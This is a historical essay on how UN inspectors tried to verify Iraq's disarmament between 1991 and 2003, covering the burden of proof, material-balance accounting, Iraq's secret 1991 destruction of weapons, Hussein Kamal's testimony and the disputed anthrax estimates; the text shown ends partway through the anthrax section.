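# Proving that Iraq had no hidden weapons: a failed attempt to certify an absence

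## What Iraq had to prove and who judged it

Between 1991 and 2003 the United Nations tried to establish whether Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq had accepted disarmament as a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War, and it had to convince international inspectors, and through them the UN Security Council, that the weapons were gone. It had not done so by March 2003, when the United States and the United Kingdom invaded, arguing that Iraq still had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led organisation that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of the disputed material in 1991.

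Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the chemical, biological and missile inspections of 2002 and 2003, told the Council in June 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence of continuing or revived weapons programmes and no significant quantities of banned items (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). He added that such items might still exist, because "there remain long lists of items unaccounted for". Inspectors called an item unaccounted for when nobody had shown that Iraq had used or destroyed it. Much of the argument before the war was about whether to treat these gaps in the evidence as hidden weapons.

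### Chronology

Iraq began its chemical weapons programme in 1968 or 1969, signed its first contract for Soviet Scud missiles in 1972 and started its first identifiable biological programme in about 1974, according to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). UNMOVIC, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, was the second of the two bodies that inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. The programmes grew quickly during the war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, when Iraq used chemical weapons and long-range missiles extensively. By January 1991 Iraq had a large arsenal of chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build a nuclear weapon.

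Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out in early 1991. On 3 April, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. The resolution created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear programmes around the world. Inspections began in May. By the end of 1998, the two bodies had carried out almost 300 inspections at more than 1,000 facilities, according to *Iraq* (Squassoni, 2003), a report for the US Congress.

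Iraq at first denied ever having had a biological or nuclear weapons programme. On 1 July 1995 it admitted making biological agents, but still denied putting them into weapons. The following month Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of programme records and made new disclosures. UNSCOM learned from these how badly Iraq had misled it for four years. Disputes over access grew worse, and the inspectors left on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

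A year later, in Resolution 1284, the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. Iraq did not admit the new inspectors, and for almost four years no UN weapons inspector worked in the country. The length of this gap was worrying because Iraq had once built most of its main chemical weapons plant in about three years, and had needed only two to build a biological plant and produce over 27,000 litres of agent there. On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. Inspectors returned on 27 November, and Iraq delivered a new declaration on 7 December. Blix wrote in UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) that the declaration ran to more than 12,000 pages, with little new in the part on banned weapons. The war began on 19 March 2003.

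### From declaration to the end of sanctions

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* first required Iraq to declare to the United Nations, within fifteen days, the locations, amounts and types of all its banned items: chemical and biological weapons, stocks of agent and the plants that made them, ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and nuclear weapons and any material usable in them. UNSCOM and the IAEA would then inspect the declared sites and any others UNSCOM designated. Iraq would surrender its chemical and biological items to UNSCOM for disposal, destroy its missiles under UNSCOM's supervision and place its weapon-usable nuclear material under the IAEA's control. After that, long-term monitoring through inspections and sensors was meant to detect any revival of the weapons programmes.

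Sanctions gave Iraq its reason to cooperate. In paragraph 22, the Council promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, once it had approved a plan to compensate Iraq's victims and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step.

Inspectors who watch a weapon being destroyed can record it themselves. Iraq destroyed part of its arsenal unilaterally in 1991, without inspectors present, so they had to reconstruct what had happened from scrap metal, paperwork and the memories of the people involved. In its report, circulated as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), UNSCOM complained that Iraq had forced it to do more forensic work than anyone had intended.

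By 1999 few members of the UN Security Council expected that work to end soon, and the Council's *Resolution 1284 (1999)* added an intermediate stage in which it would suspend sanctions without lifting them. UNMOVIC and the IAEA first had to report that a reinforced monitoring system was fully operational. If Iraq then "cooperated in all respects" for 120 days, the Council intended to suspend the civilian trade bans for renewable periods of 120 days. If either chief inspector made an adverse report, the bans would return on the fifth working day after it unless the Council decided otherwise.

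The Council did not define "cooperated in all respects" or the "key remaining disarmament tasks" that Iraq was to complete, and left both for later discussion, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained on the resolution. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999), France's representative found the criteria for suspending and lifting sanctions ambiguous, and China's asked why Iraq would comply if it could see no light at the end of the tunnel.

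### Who could certify what

UNSCOM could report that it had watched Iraq destroy a given number of shells, that laboratory results contradicted an Iraqi statement, or that a question remained open. The IAEA could do the same for nuclear material. Only the Security Council could end sanctions or rule that Iraq had disarmed for the purposes of Resolution 687, and any of its five permanent members could veto such a decision.

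A favourable report from the inspectors therefore could not suspend sanctions by itself. In the debate on Resolution 1284, China's representative argued that a positive report on cooperation should bring suspension automatically, but the adopted text expressed only an "intention" to suspend. The Council kept the same division of labour in Resolution 1441, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The chief inspectors were to report any Iraqi failure at once, and the Council would then meet to consider the situation. The central legal dispute of early 2003 was whether a government could draw its own conclusion and act on it.

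In March 1999, a panel of experts under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, accepted that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove that a whole country is free of things that are easy to hide. The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note* (1999) states that the extent to which "such uncertainty is acceptable is a policy judgement". Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty and describe what remained, but governments had to decide whether to accept it, and they had different interests and different memories of Iraq's conduct.

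### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The Council placed it on Iraq, which had to make declarations and support them. In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse the burden by insisting that UNSCOM either demonstrate that Iraq retained banned items or declare that Iraq had met its obligations. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled access to the most fundamental information, so reversing the burden would carry a high risk of serious error. This argument is strong because a government that has hidden ten warheads knows where they are, and inspectors who must accept its word until they find one will often certify a false declaration.

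UNMOVIC kept the rule. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, conceded that Iraq might not always find it easy to produce the evidence, but held that finding it was not the inspectors' task. A government that is telling the truth may be unable to satisfy this rule. If Iraq had destroyed both its weapons and the related papers, it could produce no more evidence than if it had been lying.

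The standard of proof, or how strong the evidence had to be, was much less clear. The Council asked for declarations that were full, final and complete. Blix asked for "credible" evidence. The Amorim panel noted that both inspection bodies assumed that 100 per cent verification might be unattainable, which left open how much verification would be enough. Six days before the war, Squassoni wrote that some observers considered Iraq noncompliant unless it had proven its compliance, while others wanted proof that it was producing weapons.

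Iraqi officials complained that UNSCOM had changed what Iraq had to prove. The foreign minister, a presidential adviser and a senior foreign ministry official made this case to Council members in June 1998, in *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998). They said that UNSCOM had named seven outstanding chemical issues in February 1997, settled five of them, and then added new demands about production equipment and munitions. They also quoted UNSCOM's explanation of why it would not give Iraq a "finite list". UNSCOM feared that Iraq might satisfy the list and stay silent about anything UNSCOM did not know to ask for, so that the list would replace the truth as the standard. This reasoning is sound when a government cheats, as Iraq had for years, but it also means that a government that has stopped cheating cannot end the questions by answering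 them well.

The Iraqi delegation's best evidence was an UNSCOM report of 20 June 1995. UNSCOM had judged a verified accounting of every element of the old programmes to be "beyond the realm of possibility", given the wars Iraq had fought and its destruction of weapons and documents, but was still confident that Iraq had no significant missile or chemical capability left. About seven weeks later Kamal defected. UNSCOM lost that confidence and had to revise its favourable conclusions, most of which had rested on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. It now wanted firmer evidence, although a full accounting was no more achievable than before.

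### Correct and complete declarations

UNMOVIC wanted grounds for believing that Iraq's declarations were "correct and comprehensive". A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and comprehensive if it leaves nothing out. Suppose Iraq declares forty bombs at a depot. An inspector can check that entry by going there and counting them. But the declaration is comprehensive only if there are no undeclared bombs anywhere in Iraq, and a visit to the depot cannot establish that absence.

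A single discovery can disprove a claim that nothing has been left out. When UNMOVIC asked for the names of people who had worked on the old programmes, Iraq listed fewer than 132 experts, specialists and technicians for its entire chemical weapons programme. UNMOVIC's own databases showed more than 325 people in chemical weapons research or responsible production posts at one establishment alone. Every name on Iraq's list may have been correct, but UNMOVIC could tell that others were missing only because it had independent records. Even a longer list that matched those records would not have proved that the list was complete, because both could have omitted the same people.

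In Resolution 1441, the Council decided that false statements or omissions in Iraq's new declaration, together with any failure to cooperate, would count as a further "material breach". In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend the agreement.

The problem was clearest for the years after 1998, when Iraq declared that nothing banned had happened. UNMOVIC had to verify that absence without the declared stocks and factories against which inspectors could test Iraq's account of the earlier period. An inspector can prove that a room contains no missile by looking around it, so Squassoni overstated the difficulty in calling proof of a negative logically impossible. But the task gets harder as the place grows and the object shrinks, and inspectors in Iraq had to search a whole country for what might be an artillery shell or a vial of bacteria.

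### The material balance

For weapons that Iraq admitted to having made, the inspectors' main tool was the material balance, an account that compares what a state made or imported with what it used or destroyed and what inspectors found. An invented case shows how it works. A state made 100 bombs, used 60 in a war and destroyed 30 under supervision:

100 made − 60 used − 30 destroyed under supervision = 10 unaccounted for

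The subtraction leaves ten bombs unaccounted for whether they are hidden, no longer exist or never existed. If they are not hidden, an air force unit may have dropped them without recording it, they may have burned in a bombed depot, the state may have blown them up with no inspector present, or the factory may have exaggerated its output.

The remainder is also unreliable, because it is a small difference between large numbers, and a small error in either of them can change it greatly. Five bombs are missing if the air force really dropped 65, but fifteen are missing if it dropped 55, so an error of about eight per cent in the wartime figure changes the answer by half. A similar problem arose in July 1998, when UNSCOM inspectors found an Iraqi document that gave a much lower figure for the chemical bombs used in the 1980s than Iraq had declared. UNSCOM believed the document invalidated the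 starting point of its accounting for the chemical weapons that remained in 1991.

A remainder of zero would not have proved much either. If a state makes 120 bombs, declares 100, and shows that it used 60 and destroyed 40, the account balances with 20 bombs still hidden. UNSCOM warned that many of its balances relied on totals declared by Iraq, not all of which it had verified. It declined to draw up a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either side of the account.

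In February 2003, Blix told the Security Council that a document from Iraq suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He cautioned members against jumping to the conclusion that the agent existed, but he would not exclude the possibility, and he asked Iraq to present either the agent or credible evidence that it was gone. Because the figures alone could not settle the question and the burden of proof lay on Iraq, the 1,000 tonnes stayed on the list of unresolved items. UNMOVIC reported later that month that the most common reason for such entries was a lack of documents or other evidence.

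### One hundred issues in 29 clusters

UNMOVIC used the term "unresolved disarmament issue" for a question that Iraq's evidence had not settled. Its staff started from UNSCOM's January 1999 report and the Amorim panel's March 1999 report, then worked through Iraq's declarations, suppliers' information, inspection reports and intelligence in a database of about a million entries. They identified about 100 issues and grouped them into 29 clusters under four headings: missiles, munitions, chemical and biological. One cluster covers Scud-type missiles, for example, and another covers spray devices and remotely piloted aircraft.

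Each cluster in UNMOVIC's document has four parts. The first two give the background, including Iraq's statements and UNSCOM's earlier findings. The third gives UNMOVIC's assessment of what remains open, and the fourth suggests what Iraq could do about it. UNMOVIC had evidence that conflicted with Iraq's account in only a few cases. The other issues were open because convincing evidence was missing.

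The list of suggested actions partly answered Iraq's complaint of 1998. In Resolution 1284 the Council had decided that each task required of Iraq must be "clearly defined and precise", and UNMOVIC took this as a protection against anyone changing the requirements once Iraq had supplied the evidence first asked for. UNMOVIC admitted that the protection was limited, because although it was generally not too difficult to describe an issue precisely, it was often hard to list every way Iraq might resolve it.

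To account for the years after 1998, UNMOVIC suggested that Iraq provide the names of everyone associated with the banned programmes and their employment records since 1998, allow private interviews, and help set up a system to monitor road and rail traffic. It also wanted the full names and addresses of foreign suppliers, because it had counted almost 500 missile-related imports whose source Iraq had not properly identified. Even if Iraq did all this, UNMOVIC expected to gain confidence but not full certainty. It thought stronger monitoring might compensate for old questions that proved impossible to resolve, an approach the Amorim panel had already judged workable. Such monitoring would have required inspectors to stay in Iraq for years.

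UNMOVIC intended to pick the "key remaining disarmament tasks" from the clusters and to keep updating the document as information came in, so Iraq still did not have a final list. The document is dated 6 March 2003, thirteen days before the war began.

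## The secret destruction of 1991

Many of the gaps on UNMOVIC's list came from decisions Iraq's leaders made in the spring and summer of 1991. They first kept back more than half of their banned weapons, then secretly destroyed most of these. In *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (1998), Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who then led UNSCOM, called this the inspectors' biggest problem because it affected missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons.

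### What Iraq kept back

After the ceasefire, the Iraqi presidency collected reports on the weapons that had survived the war. A committee of senior officials, including Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz, then decided to hand over only some of them. UNSCOM later concluded from Iraq's false declarations and other evidence that Iraq had planned to give up its least modern weapons, keep the equipment and technical papers it needed to restart production, and hide its entire biological programme. On 18 April 1991, Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and said it had no biological weapons programme, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

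In 1998 Butler compared what Iraq had declared with what it had retained:

| | Declared to UNSCOM | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Chemical and biological missile warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical weapons, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | none | all |

The figures for what Iraq kept back depended heavily on its own later statements, which varied. In its March 1992 admission, Iraq said it had hidden eight launchers, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the war.

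In June 1991, during a confrontation at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, IAEA inspectors photographed nuclear weapons equipment that Iraq had hidden from them. The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA flew to Baghdad at the end of the month to demand compliance. At about the same time, the committee decided to get rid of some of the hidden material, and in early July, by Iraq's account, Hussein Kamal ordered its destruction.

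Iraq later said, according to UNMOVIC, that it had kept the weapons for about two months because its existence was under threat. It said it had then destroyed them because they would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM", and that it had not meant to mislead anyone. But Iraq had also told UNSCOM that it chose its method of destroying missile parts to hide what it had bought or made, and how far the missile programme had got. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq wanted to hide exactly what it had destroyed and how much. American investigators who questioned Iraqi officials after the 2003 invasion took a similar view, that the inspections had turned out more thorough than Saddam Hussein expected and he wanted to conceal what Iraq had been able to make.

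Iraq's leaders could well have wanted both to get rid of the weapons and to hide that they had ever had them. But someone who destroys a weapon to hide that it existed will leave as little trace as possible, and then has very little to show inspectors who ask for proof that it is gone.

### Debris, dates and missing papers

Iraqi crews blew up missiles and warheads and buried the remains in the desert. They melted damaged components in foundries, sent the ingots to scrapyards, and threw gyroscope parts into rivers and canals. Iraq did not tell UNSCOM about any of this until March 1992, about nine months later, and did so only because UNSCOM had indicated that it had evidence of retained weapons.

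In November 1997 Iraq wrote to the Security Council that the destruction had been "carried out entirely unrecorded" because nobody had foreseen that Iraq would have to prove it. Iraq also said that it had destroyed most of its records of how it made and disposed of missile parts. This left both sides of the material balance uncertain.

UNSCOM doubted that all the records were missing. It had seen an Iraqi inventory of the destroyed missiles, which listed seven made in Iraq, and it wanted a similar list for more than 500 tonnes of missile propellant. Inspectors had also repeatedly found documents that Iraq claimed not to have. The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) gives one reason why some papers may never have existed. Saddam often let his ministers guess what he wanted, so investigators could not expect to find his decisions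 about weapons in writing, and the absence of such documents was not evidence either way. This explains a missing presidential order better than a missing inventory, because the soldiers and engineers who handled thousands of munitions would normally need an inventory.

The physical evidence was poor too. Iraq said that in July 1991 it sent ten lorry-loads of missile engine parts to Al Alam, near Tikrit, and blew up nine. The tenth went to a villa near Baghdad belonging to Major Izzadine al-Majid of the Special Republican Guard, who hid the parts until March 1992. After admitting the destruction that month, Iraq secretly dug up the Al Alam site, took away the assembled components to melt them down, and showed inspectors what was left.

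Inspectors could account for only 12 of an estimated 100 tonnes at Al Alam. When they confronted Iraq with this in 1997, it told them about the second excavation. The inspectors then tried to trace the ingots from five rounds of melting and could verify 50 of an estimated 200 tonnes. Iraq replied that it had put some of the material in rivers and canals. Any of these explanations might have been true, but each involved a place where inspectors had less to find. They also counted more than 100 vehicles in aerial photographs of the Al Alam area from July 1991. Iraq had mentioned ten and never explained the rest.

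Debris could closely match Iraq's declaration even when the declaration was false. In April 1992 Iraq presented what it said were the remains of 45 chemical warheads, and inspectors counted 43 nosecones, which seemed close enough. Iraq later admitted that it had planted about 25 of the nosecones, which came from conventional warheads. Only 20 of the 45 destroyed warheads had been chemical. The other 25 were biological, and Iraq could not show their remains while it denied having a biological weapons programme.

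Iraq also lied about when and where it had destroyed weapons. It said it had destroyed several missile launchers at Bismayah in July 1991, but UNSCOM checked the spots in aerial photographs from that month and saw no sign of destruction. In August 1997 Iraq changed the date to October 1991, after coaching its witnesses for six years to support the false one. In another case, inspectors found pieces of chemical or biological warheads at a spot Iraq had not declared. Iraqi officials said a farmer had dug them up a kilometre away and reburied them two metres deep. In February 1998 they admitted that Iraq had destroyed warheads there.

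Butler asked the Council whether UNSCOM should accept inaccurate declarations. It could not, since a false date might hide the removal of a weapon. But in these two cases Iraq's corrections concerned the time or place of destruction, and inspectors found no intact launcher or warhead that the earlier accounts had concealed.

Some of the evidence supported Iraq's account. Inspectors recovered thousands of pieces of imported missiles, and Butler acknowledged that several Iraqi accounts had proved correct. But no outsider had watched the destruction, and the Iraqis who had taken part worked for a government that told them what to say. The destruction of fuel and chemical or biological agents was even harder to verify, because burning a liquid or pouring it away leaves no parts to count.

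### Four years of denying a biological programme

Iraq treated its biological programme differently. It later said it had destroyed its biological weapons along with the others in the summer of 1991, but it kept the programme's main factory, Al Hakam, and denied that the programme had existed. On 8 April 1991 it sent a letter implying that it had ratified the treaty banning biological weapons. It later admitted that it still had 157 biological bombs and 25 biological warheads when it sent the letter.

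Before the first biological inspection that August, officials cleaned the equipment at Al Hakam, removed traces of the programme from another site and rehearsed answers to likely questions. They then declared a small research project on three kinds of bacteria, said it had ended a year earlier, and supported this account with ten carefully edited research papers. In September they presented Al Hakam as a civilian factory for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. They showed inspectors a fake laboratory and introduced as its director a scientist who did not take up the post until April 1992. The plant later made small amounts of protein as cover, mostly from brewers' waste.

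The cover story failed over Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient material used to grow bacteria. Late in 1994 UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had imported 39 tons of it in 1988. Iraq replied that the medium was for medical diagnosis and produced supporting documents that it later admitted having "recreated". It had already moved large amounts to a body under the health ministry with forged import papers, and in 1992 it had asked health departments to sign fake receipts for what was missing. How much anthrax Iraq could have grown with the medium was also disputed. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM reported in April 1995 a "high risk" that Iraq had bought such items for banned work and had used some of them for it.

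According to the Iraq Survey Group, Aziz told Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, that Iraq would "satisfy" him on biological weapons if his June report was favourable on missiles and chemical weapons. The report was favourable enough, and Iraq's partial admission followed on 1 July. That month Iraq also threatened to end all cooperation on 31 August unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions. In a new written declaration on 4 August, it still denied having put biological agents into weapons.

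Four days later Kamal fled to Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the new declaration and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Kamal did not meet Ekéus until 22 August, so Iraq made this admission before he had told the inspectors anything, presumably because it expected him to talk.

Iraq also blamed Kamal for the concealment. As Ekéus was about to leave Baghdad, officials took him to Haidar Farm, Kamal's chicken farm, where he found about 150 crates of documents on the weapons programmes. The story that Kamal had hidden them there was soon discredited. The farm's manager said that security officers had seized the farm about ten days earlier. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the crates, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old. Aerial photographs showed that several shipping containers had left the farm shortly before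 the visit.

The documents revealed a great deal about the programmes but had clear gaps. The crates held nothing from the defence ministry and nothing on the production techniques that Iraq had mastered. For chemical weapons, they included production records for only seven months of 1988, according to the Iraq Inquiry. UNSCOM concluded that someone had sorted the papers and that Iraq still had the missing ones. UNSCOM was right that Iraq had not handed over everything. But after the 2003 invasion, investigators learned that a Special Republican Guard colonel and his men had spent nearly two days burning about a quarter of the collection before they received orders to take the rest to the farm. Iraq could not have produced the burned papers later.

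### What Kamal told the inspectors

Ekéus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM met Kamal in Amman, with an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court. They talked for about three hours, and Smidovich's notes survive as UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995). When Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents, Kamal answered, "nothing remained". Of the chemical weapons he said, "I ordered destruction of all chemical weapons." He added that there was "not a single missile left".

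Kamal said that Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for making missiles, and nuclear designs on microfiche. He said the Special Republican Guard was hiding two Russian missile launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme. When Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers after destroying the missiles, Kamal called it "the first step to return to production". He also said that employees of the military industries had taken documents home, and he predicted "a new war of searches".

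Governments used the defection for years. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the latest UNSCOM and IAEA reports took account of "useful information" from Kamal (Hansard, 1995). President George W. Bush cited him in a televised speech on 7 October 2002, the week Congress was due to vote on authorising war, and Secretary of State Colin Powell did so before the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Both used the defection to show that Iraq had admitted its secrets only when it had to, which was largely true, but neither mentioned that Kamal had said the weapons were gone. The *Newsweek* reporter John Barry then obtained a transcript of the interview, and Democracy Now!, an American news programme, reported its contents in March 2003.

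Kamal's word deserved more weight than his government's. He had run the weapons programmes, he said he had ordered the destruction himself, and he told Ekéus he would now work against the regime. A defector who wanted to bring down Saddam had good reason to reveal hidden weapons if he knew of any. He was also willing to disclose damaging things, such as the launchers and the blueprints.

Still, he was a poor witness on details. He first said that Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons after inspections began, then that it had done so "before you came in". Both could be true if Iraq destroyed them between May 1991, when the first inspectors arrived, and August, when the first biological team did, but he did not explain the discrepancy. He knew of no inventory of the weapons that Iraq had in May 1991. He denied that Iraq had started a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel,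 although the Iraqi government had told the IAEA about it. He also denied having met the CIA since his defection, which Fischer, in *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, judged was almost certainly a lie.

More basically, Kamal could testify that he had ordered the destruction, but not that everyone had carried out the order. During the interview he sent for "Major Ezzeddin", evidently the officer with the villa, who confirmed that two missile moulds had been on his farm until 1992. Somebody had diverted them despite Kamal's order. Kamal also admitted that he had not known about some nuclear equipment that workers had recently dug up at a construction site. If Iraq could hide that without his knowledge, it might have hidden a few warheads too. The inspectors could not question him further after February 1996, when he returned to Iraq and members of his own clan killed him.

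### How much a proven liar's denial is worth

Saddam used to lie about having banned weapons, so the CIA believed that he was still lying: Time magazine summed up the agency's own later review in roughly these words. The reasoning has a sound part and a weak part, and a simple rule of probability separates them:

odds of hidden weapons after a denial = odds before it × (chance of a denial if Iraq has weapons ÷ chance of a denial if it has none)

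Iraq would have denied having hidden weapons whether or not it had them. The fraction is therefore close to one, and the denial barely changes the odds. Someone who thought the odds were three to one that Iraq had weapons should have thought the same after hearing Aziz deny it. The sceptics were right to give the denial almost no weight, but it gave them no reason to become more confident that Iraq had weapons.

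Iraq's earlier lies were better evidence of surviving weapons, but only to the extent that a government that still had weapons was more likely to tell them. Many of the lies also made sense for a government that had destroyed its weapons and was hiding what it had once made. Iraq planted the nosecones to conceal biological warheads that it had already destroyed, and it lied about Al Hakam to save the factory. Other conduct was stronger evidence against Iraq. UNSCOM caught it importing gyroscopes for long-range missiles in 1995, and established that at least three missiles had not been among those destroyed in summer 1991. A reasonable observer could take these as signs that Iraq was holding back more.

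The sceptics mistakenly treated Iraq's honesty about the past and its honesty about the present as a single question. Between the summer of 1991 and August 1995, Iraq gave a badly false account of its past, above all on biological weapons, but its statement that it no longer had such weapons was mostly true. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's capability "was essentially destroyed in 1991". In June 1995 Saddam told members of his own party that Iraq had no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995). UNSCOM's favourable judgment that month on missiles and chemical weapons also proved fairly accurate, although UNSCOM withdrew it after Kamal's defection.

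After August 1995 Iraq's account of the past became mostly accurate as well. Iraq admitted the main facts about its biological weapons, and its new declarations were broadly correct in their central claim that it had destroyed its remaining weapons in 1991. But it kept lying about how it had destroyed them. It corrected the date for the launchers in 1997 and admitted planting the nosecones in early 1998. In July 1998 it conceded that it had misled UNSCOM for the previous two years about the destruction of its missile engine parts. Each correction made Iraq's account more accurate but damaged its reputation further, because it proved that the previous version had been false. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a leadership that could expect sanctions to continue whether it revealed more or kept denying.

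If Iraq had been hiding an arsenal, some of its new disclosures should eventually have led to usable weapons. After 1995 they led mainly to old paperwork, old equipment and better descriptions of the summer of 1991. This was evidence in Iraq's favour but not proof, because a government with a small hidden stock would reveal it last. According to Gareth Porter, an American journalist, the CIA's weapons analysts told a US commission that Iraq's record of deception had led them to assume by default that it had active programmes, and that it would have taken a "well-placed reliable human source" to change their minds. Kamal had been about as well placed as anyone could be, but he could not tell them about the years after he left.

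## The missing anthrax

Anthrax was the largest gap in Iraq's account of its biological weapons. Iraq said it had made 8,445 litres before the 1991 Gulf War and had since destroyed all that was left. Inspectors concluded that Iraq had made far more, and in March 2003 UNMOVIC presumed that about 10,000 litres might still exist. After the invasion, Iraqi scientists told American investigators that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened to admit it.

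The gap in Iraq's anthrax accounting mattered because anthrax bacteria form durable spores. Iraq had made more botulinum toxin than any other biological agent, but UNMOVIC thought that any left from 1991 would have lost most of its strength by 2003. Anthrax of the same age could still be dangerous if stored properly.

### What Iraq declared

Iraq said its scientists made 20 litres of anthrax at the Al Salman research site in 1989 and 8,425 litres at Al Hakam in 1990, and none at any other plant or in 1991. By its account, they filled 50 bombs and five missile warheads, which left about 3,400 litres in bulk. The rest stayed at Al Hakam throughout the war, and staff destroyed it there in July and August 1991.

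Inspectors found evidence for parts of Iraq's account. Al Hakam's annual report for 1990, which they considered credible, supported the figure of 8,425 litres. UNSCOM recovered three intact bomb bodies and fragments of 20 others at the places where Iraq said it had destroyed its biological bombs. Laboratories found live anthrax in samples from the declared disposal ground at Al Hakam, but this could not show how much Iraq had poured out there or when.

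Other findings did not fit Iraq's account. Samples from destroyed warheads suggested that at least seven, not five, had held anthrax. UNSCOM also found traces of anthrax in a mobile storage tank and two fermenters (vessels for growing bacteria) at the Al Daura vaccine plant. The strain was consistent with the one in Iraq's weapons programme, but Iraq had said it made only botulinum toxin there.

### Two ceilings

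UNSCOM could not measure how much anthrax Iraq had made, so it estimated how much Iraq could have made. Its estimate based on the equipment available to the programme was about 22,000 to 39,000 litres, or 2.6 to 4.6 times the declared amount. Its estimate based on the growth medium that Iraq could not account for was 15,000 to 25,000 litres, or 1.8 to 3 times the declared amount.

An estimate based on equipment capacity is a maximum because it assumes that the equipment was always busy making one product. A bakery that can bake 1,000 loaves a day can bake at most 30,000 in a 30-day month, but if its ovens were idle for ten days and baked cakes for another ten, it baked only 10,000. Iraq's fermenters had also made botulinum toxin and other agents, and Iraq said that some had been idle for long periods. UNSCOM had reason to doubt the idle periods, since Iraq had also said that it used its fermenters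 fully and gave priority to making agent after August 1990. But even if the fermenters were never idle, that would not establish which agent they were making.

UNSCOM's figure was the amount of anthrax Iraq could have grown if it had used the missing growth medium for that purpose. It didn't show how much Iraq had grown. In the same way, an inspector can calculate how many loaves a baker could have made from missing flour, but the baker may have spilled it, sold it or used it for cakes. Iraq said that it had lost some of the medium and that some had been stolen.

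Both numbers in each range are upper limits on how much Iraq could have made, with the lower one calculated on more cautious assumptions. The ranges therefore do not show that Iraq made at least 15,000 litres, and neither method excluded the declared 8,445 litres. Iraq could also have exceeded the upper limits if it had fermenters or imports that UNSCOM did not know about.

The two methods are more useful together because Iraq needed both equipment and growth medium, and the scarcer one limited how much it could make. For example, UNMOVIC calculated that idle fermenters could have produced another 7,000 litres of botulinum toxin, but set the figure aside because too little growth medium was missing to make that much.

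Political speeches left out this caution. In his televised address of 7 October 2002, President Bush said that Iraq had admitted making more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other agents, and that inspectors had concluded it "had likely produced two to four times that amount". For anthrax, UNSCOM had said only that Iraq could have done so.

### UNMOVIC's 7,000 litres

In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that there were "strong indications" that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had kept some after the declared destruction date. "It might still exist," he said, in a passage quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's chapter *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*. He also reported that Iraq's new declaration omitted enough growth medium to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The omission looked deliberate because someone had renumbered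 the pages. In February Iraq acknowledged importing the medium, about 650 kilograms, and said it had counted it among its losses.

UNMOVIC set out its full reasoning on 6 March. It started from what it called credible information that Iraq's total stock of biological agent during the Gulf War, in weapons and in bulk, had been 7,000 litres larger than Iraq had declared. It did not publish the source. It thought the extra agent was most likely all anthrax, because Iraq had given anthrax priority late in 1990 and wanted a great deal of it. Iraq planned to convert 12 aircraft fuel tanks into spray tanks, each holding over 2,000 litres. Filling them would have taken more than 24,000 litres, and Iraq said it had 3,400 left. Iraq had finished only four of the tanks by the end of the war.

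UNMOVIC then tried to work out when and where Iraq could have made the extra 7,000 litres. The traces at Al Daura suggested that Iraq had made anthrax there, but the annual report for 1990 indicated that it had made none that year. This left the first half of January 1991, just before the war. A senior scientist at the plant said in an interview that the fermenters had been running then, though he could not say what they were making. UNMOVIC calculated that Al Daura and Al Hakam together could have made about 7,000 litres in those two weeks, which closely matched the information it already had.

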